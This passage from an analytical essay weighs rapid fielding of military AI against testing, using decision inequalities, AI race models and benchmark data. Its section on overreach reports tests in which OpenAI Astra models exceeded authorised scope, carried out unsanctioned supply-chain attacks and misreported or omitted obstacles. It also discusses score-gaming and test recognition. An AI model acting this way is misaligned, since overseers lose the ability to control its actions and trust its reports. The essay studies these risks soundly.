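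*China's AI Arsenal* concludes instead from the same war that training operators quickly, planning attacks and keeping drones from destroying friendly drones matter just as much as what the drones can do. The article also predicts that technical advantages will be hard to win and will not last. That prediction supports both sides of the argument. If a lead lasts six months, a country that spends three months on testing loses half of one lead, which is unlikely to decide a war. But if the country falls three months further behind in every cycle, it will never have a lead.

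Early use also teaches an army things it can't learn by watching others fight. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls China's study of the war the most systematic by any outside power, but says this study is limited because China is not fighting.

War on the Rocks argues that competition depends much more on how broadly a military integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first. On this view, giving one brigade this month's model would be worth less than having a whole army that knows how to use last year's. Chinese theorists make a similar point by comparing AI to gunpowder, which China invented but which, in the view of many Chinese, other countries turned into better weapons. Hegseth partly agrees, since he wants the whole department to use AI. But broad adoption depends on troops trusting the models,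 so good testing can speed it up.

Critics also point to technology that armies fielded early and found disappointing. In Inkstick, Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung recall the "electronic battlefield" of the Vietnam War, a network of sensors that General Westmoreland thought might be as revolutionary as the helicopter or the tank. The Viet Cong found fairly simple countermeasures. In the 1991 Gulf War, makers of laser-guided bombs claimed that one bomb would destroy one target. Government auditors later found that the air forces had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed. These cases are good reasons to distrust the claims made for new weapons, but they are weaker evidence against the premise itself, because the coalition won in 1991 and guided bombs probably helped, even if less than their makers had promised.

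In *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare*, Gertz quotes the analyst Arostegui, who says that American and allied forces willing to give forward systems more autonomy may have "a decisive speed advantage" because mandatory political oversight and ethical reviews slow PLA units down. This seems to conflict with the worry in *China's AI Arsenal* that the PLA will rely too heavily on machines because its leaders distrust their own officers. Both could be true if the Communist Party tightly controls the decision to fire while its officers take their advice from software. If Chinese units must wait for political approval, the United States has somewhat more time for testing than proponents of the argument assume.

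### Where the delay comes from

War on the Rocks lists five shortages that delay American military AI: skilled people, computing capacity, data, evaluation, and authority to operate on government networks. It reports that a new engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance. Accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing facility takes six to eighteen months, or more than two years if the facility is classified or complex. Getting a single authority to operate can take twelve to eighteen months. The data shortage is contractual as well as technical, since many contracts don't give the Pentagon the right to train AI on data from its own operations.

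An authority to operate is a kind of assurance, so the third premise is partly true. But it is based on evidence about security, from which a commander can learn almost nothing about whether the model picks the right building. Officials could shorten this process without giving up any test of alignment or reliability, for instance by letting one service accept another's approval. Congress has already written such acceptance into law, though a War on the Rocks commentary says the practice lags well behind. The commentary also grants that many of the barriers Hegseth's department removed should have gone long ago.

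The time spent testing a model's behaviour is much less clear. Suppose an evaluation takes two months and the security approval takes fifteen. If one follows the other, dropping the evaluation cuts the total from seventeen months to fifteen, about 12 per cent. If the two run side by side, dropping the evaluation would save time only if everything else took less than two months.

Frontier models now change every few months, so a two-month evaluation might take up half the time for which a model is the latest available. This is the best version of the third premise, and it explains Hegseth's 30-day target. The argument's strength depends on how much better each new version is at the job in question. Troops lose very little by waiting for a new version of a program that summarises reports.

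A shortage of staff can also slow testing unnecessarily. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half. If new systems now have to wait for the remaining testers, hiring more would shorten the wait.

The PLA's short deadlines run from the signing of a contract and are mostly for small prototypes. They show how fast an army can buy experiments, but not that China fields weapons without testing them, so this premise remains the least supported of the four. China also has barriers of its own. Many of the requests exclude companies less than three years old, which shuts out some of the firms most likely to have new ideas.

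### Weighing a single use

Whether imperfect alignment does less harm than falling behind depends on the use, as a simple inequality shows. Let v be the value of using a system once, p the probability that it fails harmfully, and L the loss if it does. The use is worthwhile if

v > p × L.

Strictly, p should count only failures beyond those that people would have caused without the system.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. With v = 1 and L = 200, the break-even probability is 1/200, or 0.5%. A system that fails 0.3% of the time has an expected loss of 0.6 per use, so each use gains 0.4 on balance. One that fails 1% of the time has an expected loss of 2, so each use costs more than it brings in. Other uses have very different break-even points:

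| Use | Value v | Loss L | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising travel rules | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Planning a supply convoy | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Nominating a building for a strike | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Warning of a nuclear attack | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A model that fails once in a hundred uses is good enough for office work and supply convoys, but not for strikes or attack warning. Commanders never have to decide about military AI as a whole, so no general verdict follows from this. Hegseth's sentence compares the total risk of delay with the total risk of misalignment. Even if he is right about the totals, he could be wrong about a particular use, such as drawing up target lists.

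The premise also says that the harm from misalignment is easier to repair. Where that is true, L is small and each mistake helps engineers lower p, but otherwise failures accumulate. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one failure in 200 independent uses is about 63%. A logistics staff can tolerate that. If a single failure could start a war, commanders have to weigh the value of the whole series of uses against that one event. Waiting, by contrast, is usually reversible, since they can field the system next year.

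Nobody knows p exactly before testing, so the information from a test has value. Suppose, again with v = 1 and L = 200, that a program's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.7%. The average is 0.4%, which is below the break-even point, so fielding the program immediately gains 0.2 per use on average. If a test could reveal the true rate, commanders would field the program only if the rate was 0.1%, gaining 0.8 per use, and would drop it otherwise. The average gain would then be 0.4 per use, twice as much. Testing first is therefore better unless the delay uses up more than half of the occasions for using the program. Real tests are less certain, so the true advantage is smaller. Still, a system can satisfy the inequality on average and be worth testing first.

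The strongest objection to waiting is that a war may break out in the meantime. Suppose a program fails 1% of the time and a year of further work would make it more reliable. War would bring many more occasions to use it, but if the value of each use, v, is still 1, each use loses 1 on average, and a thousand uses would lose 1,000. War strengthens the case for fielding the program only if it makes each use more valuable, perhaps because troops are losing without it. If v rises to 5 and the loss from a failure, L, stays at 200, the break-even failure rate rises to 2.5% and each use gains 3 on average. With a one-in-ten chance of such a war during the year and a thousand uses in it, the expected loss from having no program ready is 0.1 × 1,000 × 3 = 300. This loss is serious, since a lost war is as irreversible as any harm the program might do. It is a reason to have the program ready for an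 emergency, but it does not justify routine use beforehand, when v is still 1. War can also raise L, if a wrong strike could bring in another country.

### Models of the race

The inequality treats the rival's behavior as fixed, but in a race each side's caution depends on what it expects the other to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. The model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but the paper says it also applies to other technology races in which arriving first brings a large advantage.

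In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care which team succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

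The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk, which costs ε/n. The two balance when

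s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, complete enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

If teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut the most corners, since they have no other way to win. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. A leader who is far ahead can afford to be careful, while one who is barely ahead can't. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

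| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk falls when capability matters more relative to corner-cutting (a higher μ) and when enmity is lower. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make a weak and reckless winner less likely. Surprisingly, risk is always lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because teams that learn they are weak or nearly level with their rivals have a reason to cut corners.

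*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper, qualifies the result about information by adding decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are generally at least as dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. When it is low, public knowledge reduces the danger because rivals often discover that they are far apart and compete less. Military AI looks more like a race with low decisiveness for now, since finishing a targeting program first does not win a war. If so, better intelligence about what China has actually fielded would make both sides safer.

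Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, describes the choice as a safety-performance trade-off in which a state divides its resources between winning the race and lowering the risk of disaster. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, raising the risk of disaster. For example, an American planner would overestimate China by counting 9,000 Chinese requests for proposals as 9,000 working systems.

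It also matters who suffers from a failure. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster costs every team everything. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the player who takes it. Safe players give up part of their payoff to take precautions, and they move more slowly than unsafe players. Military failures can be of either kind. A drone crash mainly hurts the army that bought the drone, whereas a false warning of attack endangers both sides. The models can show how pressure to race produces recklessness, but their percentages are not estimates for any real weapon.

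### Whether caution slows a rival

Defenders of speed reply that the United States controls only its own choice. If it slows down and China doesn't, it accepts the disadvantages of delay and still faces Chinese weapons. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. There is some evidence for this argument. One to three years before Hegseth's memorandum, China published the requests that CSET studied, as part of a long-standing modernisation plan. A longer American test programme seems unlikely to make the PLA cancel them.

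*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the dilemma describes the real choice. When one side races, the other becomes more likely to race, so racing can leave a country worse off even by its own standards. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do, but the objection applies in part to military AI, where there is some evidence of the same effect. Probasco and her colleagues found that the PLA emphasises applications that would counter American strengths, especially at sea and in space, so what the United States deploys influences what China asks for.

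*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants competed by choosing between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. One country's caution may therefore encourage caution in its rival, but a large American lead could push China to develop AI less safely. People playing a game are very different from a defence ministry, so this evidence is only suggestive.

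Restraint is also harder when neither side can see the other's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Militaries hide far more than firms do, which is one reason agreements between states are difficult. On the whole, the defenders of speed are probably right that American caution alone would not slow China much.

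Military competition doesn't mean the United States should field whatever AI it has. For a weapon, much of what Armstrong and colleagues call safety is part of performance, though they treat it as something a team gives up to get ahead. Missile silos are an example from an older technology. The Pentagon's report on China links corruption in Chinese procurement to capability shortfalls such as malfunctioning silo lids, so anyone who counted silos would have overestimated China's strength. Drone swarms may be a similar case. Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told The Wall Street Journal that drones cannot yet perceive well enough to know where the others in the swarm are. They depend on radio links that an enemy can easily disrupt. An army that bought thousands of them after seeing a demonstration might find in the first week of a war that they were of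 little use.

A rival can also make an unreliable system worse. *China's AI Arsenal* warns that militaries have an incentive to confuse an enemy's AI by flooding social media with false signals or disrupting commercial satellite imagery. A faulty command system could then help the enemy more than having none would.

This counter-reply has limits. A cheap attack drone that misses three times in ten can still be an advantage if the enemy has nothing like it and the misses land in empty fields. The competition argument can therefore justify fielding expendable weapons that are quite imperfect. It is much weaker for software that chooses targets or advises commanders, because a failure can direct the force's own weapons at the wrong people.

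## How an unproven model fails in a weapon or command system

The inequality v > p × L compares the value of a use (v) with the probability of a harmful failure (p) multiplied by its size (L), but p covers very different kinds of failure. An AI model can misidentify what a sensor shows, invent facts, misread an instruction, refuse a lawful order, act beyond its authority or pursue a goal nobody gave it. Making one of these failures rarer may not reduce the others.

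| Failure | Mainly a failure of | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Misrecognition | Reliability, or robustness once conditions change | Wider training data, a second sensor, limits on where troops may use the system |
| Invented facts | Reliability | Giving the model source documents, training it to decline, checking its claims |
| Misread instruction | Reliability if the order was clear, alignment if it left something unsaid | Fixed formats for orders, having the model state its plan before acting |
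| Refused lawful order | Alignment with the chain of command | Different training or a different supplier |
| Action beyond authority | Alignment | Limits enforced outside the model |
| Unintended goal | Alignment | A better training objective, and again limits outside the model |

Greater capability usually reduces reliability failures, since a better recogniser mistakes fewer buses for rocket launchers. It doesn't reduce alignment failures in the same way, because a more capable system with the wrong goal will pursue that goal more effectively.

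### Misrecognition

A recognition model learns whatever patterns best predict the labels on its training pictures, and a soldier might not recognise those patterns as relevant. If most of the tanks in the training set stood on sand, sand may raise the score for "tank". The model will then miss tanks in a pine forest and mistake lorries in a desert for tanks.

An enemy can also cause such a distribution shift on purpose. Test accuracy is an average over pictures that the testers chose, and an enemy can change the mix in the field. If a canvas decoy with a small heater inside fools the model, the enemy can put out hundreds of them and push accuracy far below the test result. Engineers can add decoys to the training data or require a second sensor to confirm each target. The enemy will then look for another trick, so any measured error rate goes out of date.

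In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. War on the Rocks reports that nobody has published newer figures.

Language models can also misdescribe a scene they are given. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' statements with a reference world whose true state the testers know. On the 12 hardest settings of its grid test, GPT-5.5 made false statements 17% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 18% and the older GPT-4o 31%. The researchers picked these settings because several models did badly on them, so the rates apply to hard cases, not typical ones.

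### Invented facts

A language model builds its answer piece by piece from what is likely to come next, so it can produce a plausible name or number that is false. Suppose an analyst asks for the range of an enemy radar and mistypes its designation. The model may supply a precise range for a radar that does not exist, and a planner may then route aircraft around the wrong area.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, measured how often this happens. They generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, which they assumed the models had seen in training, and had another model grade the answers. Because they made new questions for each round, no model could have memorised the test. Their main figure is the share of wrong answers among those a model actually gave, and it ranged from 27% to 85%. The share of all questions that drew a wrong answer, calculated here from their results,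 gives a different order:

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 85% | 73% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers of any model in the test, but it guessed far more often than the Llama models. A targeting cell may be better off with a model that declines half the questions, because staff can look up a missing answer but may never notice a false one.

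In another task, Bang and colleagues asked models about nonexistent species and medicines, whose names they made by recombining real ones. Mistral 7B treated them as real 95% of the time, GPT-4o 66% and Llama 3.1 405B 11%.

War on the Rocks cites these results as the performance of "frontier models", which is misleading. Ten of the 13 models were open models, some small enough to run on a good desktop computer. The other three were GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3, and all 13 date from 2024. The results also cover only answers from memory, and models do much better when they work from a document they are given. Bang and colleagues cite a leaderboard for news summaries on which GPT-4o had an error rate of 1.5% in December 2024. Using a model to summarise an intelligence report is therefore much safer than asking it about a radar from memory.

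Newer models have improved unevenly. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on questions beyond their knowledge. When GPT-4.1 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 98–99% of the time instead of declining, while the small versions of GPT-5 did so only 3–4% of the time. But *HalluHard* (2026), a deliberately difficult test using longer conversations, still found average fabrication rates of 54% for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rates fell to 38% and 30% in a setting that apparently allowed web search, which a ship without communications would lack.

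When writing code, AI models sometimes name software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that the best of five recent models did this in 3.6% of its package mentions, about the same rate as the best model of 2024, although most of the five were not their developers' strongest. An enemy who learns which names models tend to invent could publish malicious code under those names.

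### Misread and refused orders

An AI agent takes orders in ordinary language, which it can misinterpret. "Clear the bridge" could mean moving refugees off it, checking it for mines or killing the soldiers who hold it. A human lieutenant would know from the situation which was meant. A model also uses the situation to interpret orders, so an enemy can mislead it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) points out that planted intelligence or spoofed sensors can change how an agent interprets an authentic order.

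Sahoo proposes a test for this before deployment. Operators write N representative orders and record what they mean by each. A red team, whose members play the enemy, adds misleading context, and the testers compare the agent's interpretation with the recorded meaning. The score is

IAS = 1 − (1/N) × Σ d(intended, actual),

where d is the distance between two meanings, from 0 for the same to 1 for completely different. The agency that buys the system sets a minimum score, and no agent below it may be deployed.

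Nobody has yet reported running this test on a military agent. It would improve on asking whether an agent "works", because officers must write down what they intend before they see what the agent does. But an average is the wrong summary for critical uses. An agent that interprets 99 orders perfectly and one completely wrongly scores 0.99, even if the order it got wrong was "hold fire". A separate limit on the worst error among orders involving force would fix this. The choice of d also matters, because a measure based on wording would treat "engage" and "do not engage" as similar.

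A refusal is easier to notice than a misreading, and an officer can then do the work by hand. Johns, Jin and colleagues measured refusals in *ARMOR 2025* (2026) as part of a test of military law and doctrine. They used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to draft questions from the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps training material on rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. People then checked the drafts, leaving 519 questions with three possible answers each. One asks what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit must take feasible precautions.

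The 21 models' average accuracy ranged from 81% for Mistral 7B to 95% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, compared with 33% for guessing. Models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning than on plain rules. Only six refused any questions. A Qwen model had the highest refusal rate, at 1.7% (nine questions), and refused questions about the law of neutrality. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger refusals in two other models.

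These refusal rates probably understate the problem for targeting. Johns and colleagues removed violent content from the questions so that it would not trigger safety filters, but an officer planning a strike can't leave it out. Most of the models were also small or old, since the researchers wanted ones that could run on equipment in the field. The models had to choose the right rule from a list, which is much easier than following it during a long operation. Johns and colleagues acknowledge this limit and conclude that using general-purpose models for military decision support without further controls is premature. That conclusion rests more on what the benchmark leaves out than on the scores, which are fairly good.

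### Action beyond authority and unintended goals

Suppose a staff officer asks an agent to map an enemy's computer network, and the agent breaks into a telephone company in a neutral country because that is the easiest route. The agent has understood the order and carried it out competently, but it has also attacked a neutral state. Training can produce this behaviour unintentionally. Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks also rewards it for getting past obstacles, and the agent may treat a missing permission much like any other obstacle unless the training penalises ignoring it.

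In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults of this kind. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (Digital Trends) reports that it was also less likely than its predecessor to stop before a task was complete, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said balancing such persistence against staying in scope remains difficult. Armies want an agent that has lost contact with its headquarters both to persist and to stay in scope.

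GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release earlier that month, showed a related problem when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated cyber operations. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it continued after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its scope, then took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Even so, more data on the rules would not have helped in the runs where the model had already identified the rule.

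False reporting makes overreach worse, because staff can't correct what they don't know about. An agent may also accept a correction without changing much. Sahoo illustrates this with a hypothetical mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. The enemy feeds three of them false data about a valuable target, and the commander orders them to ignore it. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the order and then makes only 40% of the change the commander intended. Sahoo would certify agents by this ratio of actual to intended change, requiring at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones.

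An agent can also pursue an unintended goal while staying within its authority, like the target-ranking program that learned to seek officers' approval. If an air-defence command judged its software by how few radar tracks remained unidentified, the software could raise its score by labelling doubtful tracks as hostile, and nobody might object until a battery fired at an airliner. Forbidding particular actions does little to prevent this, because the command chose the wrong measure.

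The findings about OpenAI's models are evidence of overreach in pursuit of assigned tasks, but they don't show that any model, let alone one in military service, has a lasting goal of its own. OpenAI does not treat training as enough protection. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says of the company's research phase that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI therefore confines models in training to isolated machines with no live internet access. A military equivalent would be a drone whose weapon cannot fire outside a set area, whatever the model's output, because a separate and much simpler device controls the firing circuit.

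### Why copies fail together

Armies often make up for unreliable equipment by fielding more of it. If one gun in ten jams, the battery can still fire. This works because guns mostly jam for separate reasons. A thousand drones running the same model have the same parameters, so an input that fools one will probably fool the others.

Suppose each drone misidentifies its target in 1% of engagements. If the errors are independent, a thousand engagements will produce roughly ten mistakes, scattered over the front. If they all come from one weakness, such as a paint pattern the model can't handle, there may be none for weeks and then hundreds in an hour once the enemy starts using that paint. The long-run average could be the same, but a commander can plan around scattered errors far more easily than clustered ones.

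Adding copies of the model to check each other helps little for the same reason. If nine reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand. Nine copies that always make the same errors will still be wrong in one case in ten.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, and σ² the variance of one agent's error. The average error of N agents then has variance (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ). Setting this equal to σ²/N_eff, the variance for N_eff independent agents, gives

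N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As the number of agents N grows, the effective number of independent agents, N_eff, approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of ρ = 0.7, N_eff is about 1.4 whether there are ten agents or a thousand.

This value of ρ comes from an experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet against each other on questions with two possible answers. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy working alone, and forty copies did not improve on that. The researchers traced much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers align a model by rewarding the answers that raters prefer. In one model with 70 billion parameters, this step raised ρ from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. Preference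 training can therefore improve each copy while making a group of copies less useful as a check.

Buying from several suppliers helps only partly, because models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. When Begin and colleagues compared models from different families, ρ fell to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions.

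Some of this agreement may only reflect questions that are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of excess agreement depends on how independence is defined, and that ignoring difficulty can make models seem more alike than they are. The experiments also didn't involve weapons. Drones that see a vehicle from different angles should make the same mistakes less often than models that read the same question. But a targeting cell that sends the same picture to several copies of a model gets little protection from the extra copies.

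Officers differ in experience and in what they notice, so nobody can deceive all of them with one set of numbers, even though they are not fully independent because they attend the same schools and read the same briefings. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that applies to this choice: a shared rule can look best to each person who adopts it and still leave the group worse off than if it had relied on independent judges who are individually less accurate. If every brigade sensibly chose the best available model, the whole army would share a single weakness.

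The advantage of identical copies is that when engineers fix a fault in one drone, they can fix it in all of them the same night.

### New models within 30 days

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly, so Hegseth's 30-day deadline for making new models deployable never started. Because the deadline depends on public release, the Pentagon benefits when a developer withholds a model. But the Pentagon does not control those decisions, and developers make them with office workers and programmers in mind.

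Release also doesn't mean that a model's faults have been fixed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after cancelling the earlier version, so the 30 days run until 17 December. OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Leaving out an obstacle is a nuisance in a supply plan, but a commander who is told that a route is clear when the agent has found a minefield could lose a company.

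GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within its limits, which undermines the rule's assumption that the latest model is the best one to have. A unit that had tested the predecessor could not have relied on those results for the new version. Before replacing a model in a critical system, it would need to compare the two versions on scope, reporting and refusals as well as on skill. Thirty days may be enough for that comparison if the tests already exist and staff are ready to run them, but War on the Rocks reports that the department relies on benchmarks from its suppliers.

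A developer's rating of a model's misalignment risk as low would also not be enough, because it covers only the uses and safeguards the developer considered. A military version may have access to weapons data and fewer usage limits, and the harm from a failure, L, may be thousands of times larger. The rating would be useful evidence for GenAI.mil but only a starting point for Agent Network.

### What narrow systems avoid

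A sceptic can reply that most of these worries concern chatbots and agents, while most weapons contain much simpler software. A program that finds tanks in pictures can't make plans or decide to do something outside its task. It also can't refuse orders given in language, because it doesn't take any. Sahoo agrees about older automation, writing that "a waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction".

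Testers of a missile seeker that only matches shapes can mostly ignore deliberate overreach and false reporting, and concentrate on whether it misidentifies targets. Narrow systems like this are also more stable test subjects, because they do one task and stay fixed, while suppliers replace general-purpose models every few months. Officials could therefore field much military AI faster if they checked each system only for the failures it can have.

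But a narrow system can still have the wrong objective. A badly chosen score is enough to make air-defence software label doubtful tracks as hostile, even if the software has no understanding of the world. Narrow systems also misidentify things, and their copies are at least as likely to fail together as copies of a language model.

The reply also doesn't cover the systems the Pentagon is now adopting. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude, a general-purpose language model, through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Agent Network is to go further by using agents for battle management. Such an agent may call on several narrow programs, such as one that finds vehicles and another that matches them with weapons. Even if each program is well tested and strictly limited, the agent chooses which images go to the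 program that finds vehicles and what happens to its results.

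## Human judgment as a baseline and a safeguard

Defenders of early deployment respond to these failures with two arguments. The first is that soldiers also misidentify targets and misread orders, so a model only has to make these mistakes less often than they do. The second is that an imperfect model is safe enough as long as a person makes the final decision. The first argument weakens the second, because the more mistakes people make, the less protection their final decision provides.

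### The human error rate

Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, is a leading advocate of the first answer. In 2021, as vice-chairman of a national commission on AI, he said there was a moral imperative to at least pursue the hypothesis that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than people. As evidence, he says misidentification accounted for about half of the US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan that researchers examined.

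The figure probably goes back to Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy. According to benvanroo, in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, Lewis's Joint Civilian Casualty Study for General David Petraeus kept finding the same causes of civilian casualties: misidentification, outdated intelligence, too little knowledge of how people in an area normally move, and bad estimates of the damage around a target. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* later drew on several thousand real incidents and said that nobody had described in detail how civilian harm comes about. The full casualty study is classified. If Work's figure of one half comes from it, outsiders can't check which incidents the researchers counted or what they meant by misidentification.

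Even if the figure is right, it is a share of casualties, not an error rate. Ten misidentifications could account for half of the deaths whether they happened in 100 strikes or in 10,000, but a machine would have to be far more accurate to improve on the human record if there were 10,000. The other half includes civilians who die because nobody saw them, because a strike sets off stored explosives, or because they walk into the area after the weapon is on its way. Better recognition software might find more of the unseen people, but it would not prevent the explosions. Some misidentifications also have little to do with eyesight. A soldier may see clearly that a man is digging beside a road and still not know whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch.

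Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war. He embraces AI tools for targeting, but says that policy restrictions, rather than a lack of intelligence or technology, limited planners' decisions in Afghanistan.

Still, Work is right that people make terrible mistakes of this kind. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

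### People and machines at the same task

Testing Work's hypothesis requires people and software to identify the same things under the same conditions. In such a test by the 18th Airborne Corps, its analysts identified 84% correctly and Maven 60%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg's 2024 account. These figures are old for software, and a current version may well do better. But in this test, the best-known public comparison, Maven did not meet the standard implied by Work's argument.

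Even if Maven had outperformed humans, the comparison would still have left out the number of decisions. Suppose analysts can assess 50 targets a day and get 16% wrong, which makes eight errors. Software that gets only 8% wrong but assesses 1,000 targets makes 80 errors, ten times as many. A commander might accept the extra errors if the additional targets are worth it, but knowing that the software is more accurate than a human isn't enough to decide that.

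A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error: missing a target and flagging something that isn't one. If ten of the 1,000 vehicles in a valley are rocket launchers, a program that finds nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 990 vehicles classifies nearly 99% of the total correctly. But it flags about ten other vehicles along with the nine launchers, so more than half of its list is wrong. People with the same error rates would produce the same list if they checked every vehicle, but an analyst is more likely to look only at those that other evidence has already made suspicious.

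The test also compares people with the machine, while most armies plan to use them together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The combination tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. On the 2024 numbers, an analyst using Maven could therefore do better than either alone. If Maven becomes more accurate than its users, the same research suggests that their corrections will start to make it worse. That would weaken both claims about people, since the machine would have beaten the human baseline just as the human check stopped adding accuracy. However, few of the pooled experiments resembled targeting, and accuracy isn't the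 only reason to keep a person involved, since an officer can answer for a decision before a court.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. In an error of omission, someone fails to notice a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

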